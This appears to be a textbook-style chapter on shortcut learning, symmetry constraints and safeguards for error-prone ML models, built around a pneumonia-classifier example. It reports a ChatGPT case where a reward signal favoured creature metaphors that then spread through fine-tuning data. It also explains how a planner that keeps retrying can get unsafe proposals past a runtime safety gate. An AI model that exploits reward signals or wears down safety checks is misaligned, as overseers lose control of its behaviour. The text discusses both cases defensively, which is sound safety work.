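In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that a stricter bottleneck, which passes on yes-or-no concepts instead of probabilities, leaks less but often makes a model less accurate and harder to train. A team can test for leakage, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so if the model still predicts well, its concept scores must be carrying information other than the concepts.

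Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful because a list of concepts is rarely complete. When Parisini's group removed some concepts from a skin-lesion dataset, a classifier given the true values of the remaining concepts fell from 99.9% to 84.0% accuracy. But leakage that can supply missing medical evidence can also reveal which hospital the data came from. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. A team trying to block a shortcut would do better to add the missing concepts to the list than to allow leakage.

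### The case for soft preferences

Wilson argues that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The data may follow a symmetry only approximately, and a model that can't represent the exceptions will never learn them. He recommends a flexible model with a penalty on complexity, like the polynomial mentioned earlier, whose penalty grows with the power of each term:

$$f(x,w) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j, \qquad \mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \quad \gamma > 1$$

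The first part of the loss measures the fit to the data and the second is the penalty. With $\gamma = 10$, powers up to 15, and the three data points $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the line $y = x$ and the curve $y = x^3$ both fit perfectly, but the penalty is 10 for the line and 1,000 for the curve. The perfect fit with the lowest penalty has a weight of about 0.99 on $x$ and 0.01 on $x^3$. At $x = 2$ it predicts 2.06, compared with 2 for the line and 8 for the curve.

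Now suppose that repeated measurements at $x = 2$ give 8. With a squared-error loss and noise of standard deviation 1, each measurement adds $(8-2)^2/2 = 18$ to the line's loss. After 55 measurements, the line's extra loss is 990, which equals the difference between the penalties. With any more, the cubic is the better choice. In practice, the weights would shift gradually. A model limited to straight lines could never switch to the cubic. In Wilson's test, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as unpenalised 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials on three problems, at every dataset size.

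Residual pathway priors, which Finzi and colleagues introduced, treat a symmetry as a soft preference. They add an unconstrained layer to each equivariant layer and penalise the unconstrained weights much more heavily than the equivariant ones, by a factor of 100,000 in the experiments on simulated physical systems. The model therefore uses the unconstrained layers mainly for what the equivariant layers can't explain.

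When the symmetry was exact, this model did about as well as a strictly equivariant network. When the researchers broke the symmetry slightly, for example by adding wind to a double pendulum, it did better than both the strict network and an ordinary one. When they built in the wrong symmetry, it matched the ordinary network, while the strict one could not make accurate predictions. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the error rate was 12.6% with a soft preference for shift symmetry, 12.0% for a convolutional network, and 37.6% for an ordinary fully connected one. The preference doesn't always help, and the ordinary network was more accurate at predicting the movements of a simulated four-legged robot.

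### When the data should not be able to overrule the designer

A soft preference is forgiving because enough data can overrule it, but this is a weakness when the data are misleading. In the two-hospital example, adding the hospital to a predictor that uses only the lungs lowers the log-loss by about 0.20 per scan. Suppose the team adds a fixed penalty of 1,000 to the total loss if the model uses the scanner mark. With 2,000 scans, using the mark would lower the total log-loss by only about 400, so the model would not use it. With 10,000 scans from the same hospitals, the reduction would be about 2,000, and the model would use the mark. The team could keep raising the penalty, but a penalty too large for any dataset to overcome is effectively a hard constraint.

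Some uses also need more certainty than a preference can give. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. One test rotates a cluster of atoms and checks that the predicted energy stays the same and the predicted forces rotate with the cluster. Models with built-in rotational symmetry pass to within rounding error, while models that learned the symmetry from rotated examples keep some dependence on orientation.

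Small violations can matter because a simulation repeats them at every step. A false sideways stress, for example, can slowly tilt a simulated crystal out of shape. Many equivariant models can make this error because they build in rotations but not reflections. Averaging the predicted stress over a structure and its mirror image removes almost all of the error but doubles the computation.

Hard constraints are also useful when data are scarce, because the model doesn't have to spend examples on learning the symmetry. An unconstrained model can catch up through augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the data. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, found that augmentation closed the gap in data efficiency after enough passes through the data. But the copies have to cover the whole symmetry. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training,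 buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), augmentation brought an unconstrained model up to the constrained model's task performance but never made it exactly symmetric. When the copies covered only some of the rotations, making the model larger didn't produce equal performance or exact symmetry.

### Whether built-in symmetry still pays at scale

Many researchers expected large models to make built-in symmetry unnecessary. The best-known model to drop it is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 abandoned AlphaFold 2's equivariant design, and that other projects have since done the same because data augmentation is simpler and takes less compute.

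Several controlled comparisons favour built-in symmetry. Brehmer's group found that equivariant transformers did better than ordinary ones on a task about interacting rigid bodies, at every compute budget they tried. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained models on up to 34 million molecules and found that the error fell as a power of training compute. The exponent was 0.14 for a network without built-in rotational symmetry and 0.40 for the one with the most detailed equivariant features. Ten times as much compute would cut the error by about 28% for the first and 60% for the second, so the gap grows with scale. Training the unconstrained network with an added loss penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change its exponent.

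Their unconstrained network wasn't a transformer, because transformers were unstable in their setup, so the result doesn't directly cover models like AlphaFold 3. *Zatom-1* (2026) compares an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one on molecules, and the equivariant version learned faster and had higher validation scores.

*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against hard constraints. Its transformer learned symmetry from rotated examples, and matched or beat published models on several molecular properties with less computation. The transformer's symmetry errors shrank as it grew, and were too small to matter for most of the quantities calculated. The paper also shows how a hard constraint can exclude the right answer. Equivariant models often leave out fine angular detail to save computation,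 and in a test on gold crystals, models that left out too much could not fit some targets at all.

These results are compatible, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how quickly error falls with training compute, while Abbott's group compared the accuracy of finished models and the compute needed to run them. Built-in symmetry can still help at scale, but a team that needs many predictions, each using little compute, may reasonably prefer to let the model learn the symmetry.

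### Why simplicity can favour the shortcut

A complexity penalty works well against chance patterns because a short rule that fits many cases is unlikely to do so by luck, as the countable-hypothesis bound makes precise. It works less well against shortcuts, which are often short rules too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a dataset in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones could each predict the label. The networks used only the simple one. Scrambling it reduced their AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the others had no effect. Similarly, the XOR network learned its one-number shortcut first.

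*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains when more data can help. It treats learning as compression, measured by the total bits needed to describe a rule and correct its predictions. Suppose the hospital rule takes 100 bits to describe, and a much better lung rule, right 98% of the time, takes 5,000. Correcting the predictions takes 0.47 bits per scan for the hospital rule and 0.14 for the lung rule. The lung rule saves about 0.33 bits per scan, so it needs fewer total bits after roughly 15,000 scans.

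Training would never come to favor the original lung rule, because it is less accurate than the hospital rule at A and B. More data can even do harm if the unwanted cue is the more complicated one, such as a subtle texture in the scanner noise. A small dataset may not justify the added complexity of learning that cue, but a large one would.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether the training data should be able to override the designer's beliefs. A soft preference is safer when the designer's belief is reasonable but uncertain and the data come from conditions like those in which the model will be used, because enough data can correct a mistake. The constraint should be hard if the designer distrusts the data, or if the model must never use a particular cue, however predictive it is. A hard constraint also suits a symmetry that holds without exception, as long as the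 model can still represent the right answer and enforcing the symmetry exactly is worth the computation it requires.

For the pneumonia classifier, the team could crop each scan to the chest, but it would probably still need to balance the hospitals in the training data.

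## Designing the surrounding system for a model that will err

Cropping the scans and balancing the hospitals deal only with cues somebody has thought of, and an audit before deployment can easily miss others. The team should assume that its classifier still has a shortcut nobody has found, and design the surrounding system so that the shortcut does little harm.

Kästner's textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating every model as an unreliable component, any of whose predictions may be wrong. Engineers can't do much about the model's mistakes, but they can still make the whole system reliable by adding safeguards, so that several things must go wrong at once to cause harm. His main example is a driverless train with a vision model that checks whether anyone is standing in the doorway. If the doors also have pressure sensors, they will trap a passenger only if the model and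 the sensors both fail, or if an operator overrides them.

Kästner warns against treating a model's errors as random. An obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time may still miss every wheelchair user.

### Hidden connections

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes the problem of entanglement. A model mixes its inputs, so changing one can change how much all the others matter. The paper calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

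Suppose every scan from A and B has a printed hospital code as well as the scanner mark. The two always agree, so training might split the hospital's contribution of 2.20 equally between them. If both hospitals then stop printing the code, the mark contributes 1.10, less than the 1.73 from the lungs. The diagnosis flips for all 2,200 patients whose hospital and lungs disagree, although nobody changed the model. This change would happen to help at a new hospital.

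Sculley and colleagues also warn about undeclared consumers, which are people or programs that use a model's output without its developers knowing. Suppose the bed planners at A and B add up the classifier's probabilities to forecast pneumonia cases. With the best two-cue predictor, the totals are correct: 4,500 at A and 500 at B. Then the team gives the four groups equal weight to remove the shortcut. Each cloudy scan now counts as 0.85 of a case and each clear one as 0.15, so the forecast falls to 3,480 at A and rises to 1,520 at B. The change makes the classifier safer for new hospitals but makes the bed forecast wrong, and the team may not find out. To prevent this, the team can require everyone who uses the output to register, and warn them before each change.

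### Limiting what a prediction can trigger

How much harm a wrong prediction does depends on how the surrounding system uses it. Suppose 100 of the next 1,000 patients at a hospital that uses B's scanner have pneumonia. The hospital rule would call all 1,000 healthy. If the system removes "healthy" scans from the radiologist's queue, nobody will read the scans of the 100 patients who are ill. If it uses the output only to decide which scans to read first, the order will be useless, but a radiologist will still read every scan.

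A system can also prompt a person to confirm each prediction. At the third hospital, which uses A's scanner, the hospital rule would flag every patient for pneumonia, and 900 of every 1,000 alerts would be false. Kästner points out that people who get too many prompts start clicking them away, so this safeguard may be least effective when the model makes the most mistakes. He recommends automation mainly where mistakes are unlikely, minor or easy to limit in other ways. A user can easily correct a thermostat that picks the wrong temperature, but a hospital may not be able to undo the harm of sending a patient home untreated.

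### Checking against other evidence

A check is most useful when it doesn't depend on the data that misled the model. Kästner describes a train in which a learned model controls the speed and a separate controller applies the brakes if a gyroscope detects dangerous leaning. Similarly, a pneumonia system could refuse to clear any patient with a fever or low blood oxygen. The scanner mark can't affect these measurements, though the check would miss ill patients who have neither sign.

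Checks can fail if the model is allowed to keep trying. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) considers a gate that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If a planner submits ten unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. The paper proposes that the gate compute the whole set of safe actions before the planner proposes anything. The risk is then the probability that this set contains any unsafe action, however often the planner tries.

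They also prove a limit on any such gate. If two situations look identical to the gate but require different safe decisions, its probability of approving something unsafe and its probability of failing to be useful add up to at least 1. A gate that approves something unsafe at most 5% of the time can therefore be useful at most 5% of the time. Avoiding this limit requires measuring something that differs between the two situations.

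### Why a second model may add little

Teams often use another model as the check. If two models each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong in 1% of cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors:

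$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With two error rates of 10%, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the pneumonia team trains two networks and both learn the hospital rule, the networks make the same prediction for every patient. Both are wrong for the same 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, and for 90% of patients at the third hospital.

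Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of models, using 15 open-weight language models that judged whether claims were true. The correlation averaged about 0.25 on false claims. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between these classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. That share also depends on how often each classifier errs, and a less similar model isn't necessarily more accurate.

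Different models can make the same mistakes, and better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

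Voting also fails when most models make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on maths problems and found that no model solved 5.2% of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

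In medical imaging, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested groups of four different pretrained networks on outlining organs and tumours. They calculated how many independent networks each group was worth:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their failures. Groups of four were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent networks on average, depending on the task.

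Models may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard, so correlated failures don't prove that the models share a shortcut. Whatever the cause, a team relying on one model to catch another's mistakes will catch fewer of them than if the models failed independently.

Redundancy works better when the components use different evidence. Kästner suggests combining cameras with radar. If one pneumonia model follows the hospital rule and the other the lung rule, they are both wrong about only 150 of the 10,000 patients. They disagree about 2,200, whose scans can go to a doctor. At the third hospital they would disagree about 78% of patients instead of 22%, so the team could tell that something had changed. Different algorithms may also help. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that convolutional networks' errors on small photographs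 were only weakly correlated with those of other types of model trained on the same data. However, they hadn't tuned the models for accuracy, and on house prices the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated.

### Letting the model abstain

An alternative to using a second model is selective prediction, in which the system withholds predictions when the model is unsure. If $c(x)$ is the model's confidence on input $x$, the system uses the prediction only when $c(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that get a prediction, and risk as the average loss on those cases. Raising $\tau$ reduces coverage and is meant to reduce risk.

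This appears to work well on the two-hospital data. The best two-cue predictor assigns its diagnosis a probability of 98% when the hospital and lung cues agree and 61% when they don't. With a threshold of 90%, it diagnoses only the 7,800 of the 10,000 patients on whom the hospital rule and the lung rule agree, and 98% of those diagnoses are correct.

At the third hospital, the predictor gives a diagnosis for only the 220 patients in every 1,000 who have cloudy lungs. It assigns each of them a 98% probability of pneumonia, but only 85 (39%) have it. A network that had learned only the hospital rule would assign every patient a 90% probability of pneumonia and be right about 10% of the time, and no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model's confidence comes from the same training data as its predictions, so it can't show that the data were misleading.

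Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found related problems on five datasets with known shortcuts. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy fell on celebrity photographs. On sentence pairs, abstaining on half the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

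Abstaining on low-confidence predictions can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another. Suppose each prediction's score is its confidence, counted as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Abstaining removes the scores nearest zero. If a group starts at 90% accuracy, removing every score within one standard deviation of zero raises its accuracy to about 98%. If it starts at 40%, the same cut lowers its accuracy to about 32%, because more of its confident predictions are wrong than right.

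This can hurt the patients who most need the model. One of the datasets contained chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube and then miss the fluid in patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Adjusting the confidence scores to match observed error rates usually won't help. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that the usual adjustments rarely change the order of the scores, so the model still abstains on much the same cases. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved accuracy in every group when they trained models with group DRO, but this method needs group labels, which nobody has when the shortcut is unknown.

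### Falling back to a simpler component

When the model abstains or fails a check, something else has to take over. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a complex, unverified controller runs a system until the system nears an unsafe state, and a simpler, verified controller then takes over. The general approach is called runtime assurance, and *GURU* (2026) notes its use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

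*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) tested a fallback for a learned driving model in simulation. The fallback detects obstacles from laser measurements using geometry, and is proven to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The researchers made the learned model miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the model alone and in none of the ten with the fallback.

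When the obstacle was moved to the next lane, where it was harmless, the model alone finished the route every time. With the fallback, the car stopped unnecessarily and finished only once. When the fallback could also use the learned model's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven times out of ten and still never crashed.

That improvement makes the fallback depend partly on the model it is meant to guard against. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the other. In their test, a single network produced both outputs, so a shortcut could plausibly affect both, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. It also assumes that the sensors work and that the obstacles don't move.

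Pneumonia has no simple geometric test that anyone could verify this way. The classifier's fallback is a radiologist, who is slower and also makes mistakes but is unlikely to diagnose pneumonia from the scanner mark.

### Monitoring and rolling back

Some failures will get past all of these safeguards, so someone has to watch the system in use. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists changes that can make an imaging model worse, including new scanners, new protocols and different patients. Inputs and outputs are the easiest things to monitor. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Okunola notes that monitoring them can miss changes that matter to patients, and that monitoring outcomes requires correct diagnoses, which may not be available.

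Each scan from the third hospital looks much like one from hospital A, so an alarm for unusual images might never go off. An alarm on the outputs would, because the hospital rule now predicts pneumonia for everyone instead of for half of all patients. But an outbreak of pneumonia would also raise the share of positive predictions, so the team would need some confirmed diagnoses to tell an outbreak from a model error. The team should also break the results down by scanner, ward and type of patient.

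Automation can remove the records that monitoring needs. If software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, hospitals no longer have radiologists' reports to audit it against. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the software calls normal. If 10% of those patients are ill, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. If only one in 200 is ill, a sample of 50 will include none of them 78% of the time, and it takes about 600 scans to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

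Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on it. The team should decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the model and who has the authority to do so. It should keep the previous version and its settings, and test that it can switch back. The previous version may have learned the same shortcut, particularly if the team trained it on the same scans, so the hospital also needs to be able to work without the model. Switching back can also disrupt people who rely on the newer outputs, such as the bed planners.

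### When outputs become training data

A deployed model can also influence the data used to train its successor. Suppose the team collects new scans from A and B, and doctors diagnose half of the patients independently and accept the hospital rule's answer for the rest. The hospital rule will match 95% of the new labels, up from 90%, and the hospital's contribution to the log-odds will rise from 2.20 to 2.94. The lung rule will match only 81.5%, down from 85%. The hospital rule will also score 95% on held-out scans labeled the same way, so the shortcut will look like an improvement.

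OpenAI documented a loop of this kind in ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits. The analysis showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

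Breaking the figures down by personality setting helped locate the cause. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to encourage the personality had been giving higher scores to answers with creature metaphors.

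The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the model's habit of using creature words spread to other personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that rewarded answers contained these words, the model then used them more often, and some of its answers became fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

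The monitoring worked in this case partly because the habit showed up as odd words, which someone noticed and knew to count. A preference spread thinly over thousands of answers, like the traces in subliminal learning, would leave no particular word to search for. A more general precaution is to record which training examples a model wrote or influenced, and keep a test set labeled by people who haven't seen the model's output. For the pneumonia classifier, the lung rule would still score 85% on such a test set and the hospital rule 90%, so the team could at least tell that the apparent improvement to 95% was false.

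### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard uses some of the time or money that the model was meant to save. With the 90% threshold, doctors at A and B have to read 2,200 of the 10,000 scans. At three minutes each, that takes 110 hours, and the patients concerned wait longer for a result. These scans are also harder than average because the evidence conflicts. At the third hospital, doctors would have to read 78% of the scans, and the model would still be wrong about most of the others.

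Monitoring takes staff time too. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice in radiology as largely manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. Hospitals may be tempted to cut safeguards that seem wasteful because they rarely catch anything, but such cuts can be hard to reverse. If a hospital cuts its radiology staff because the model handles 78% of the scans, it will have too few people to read them all when it needs to switch the model off.
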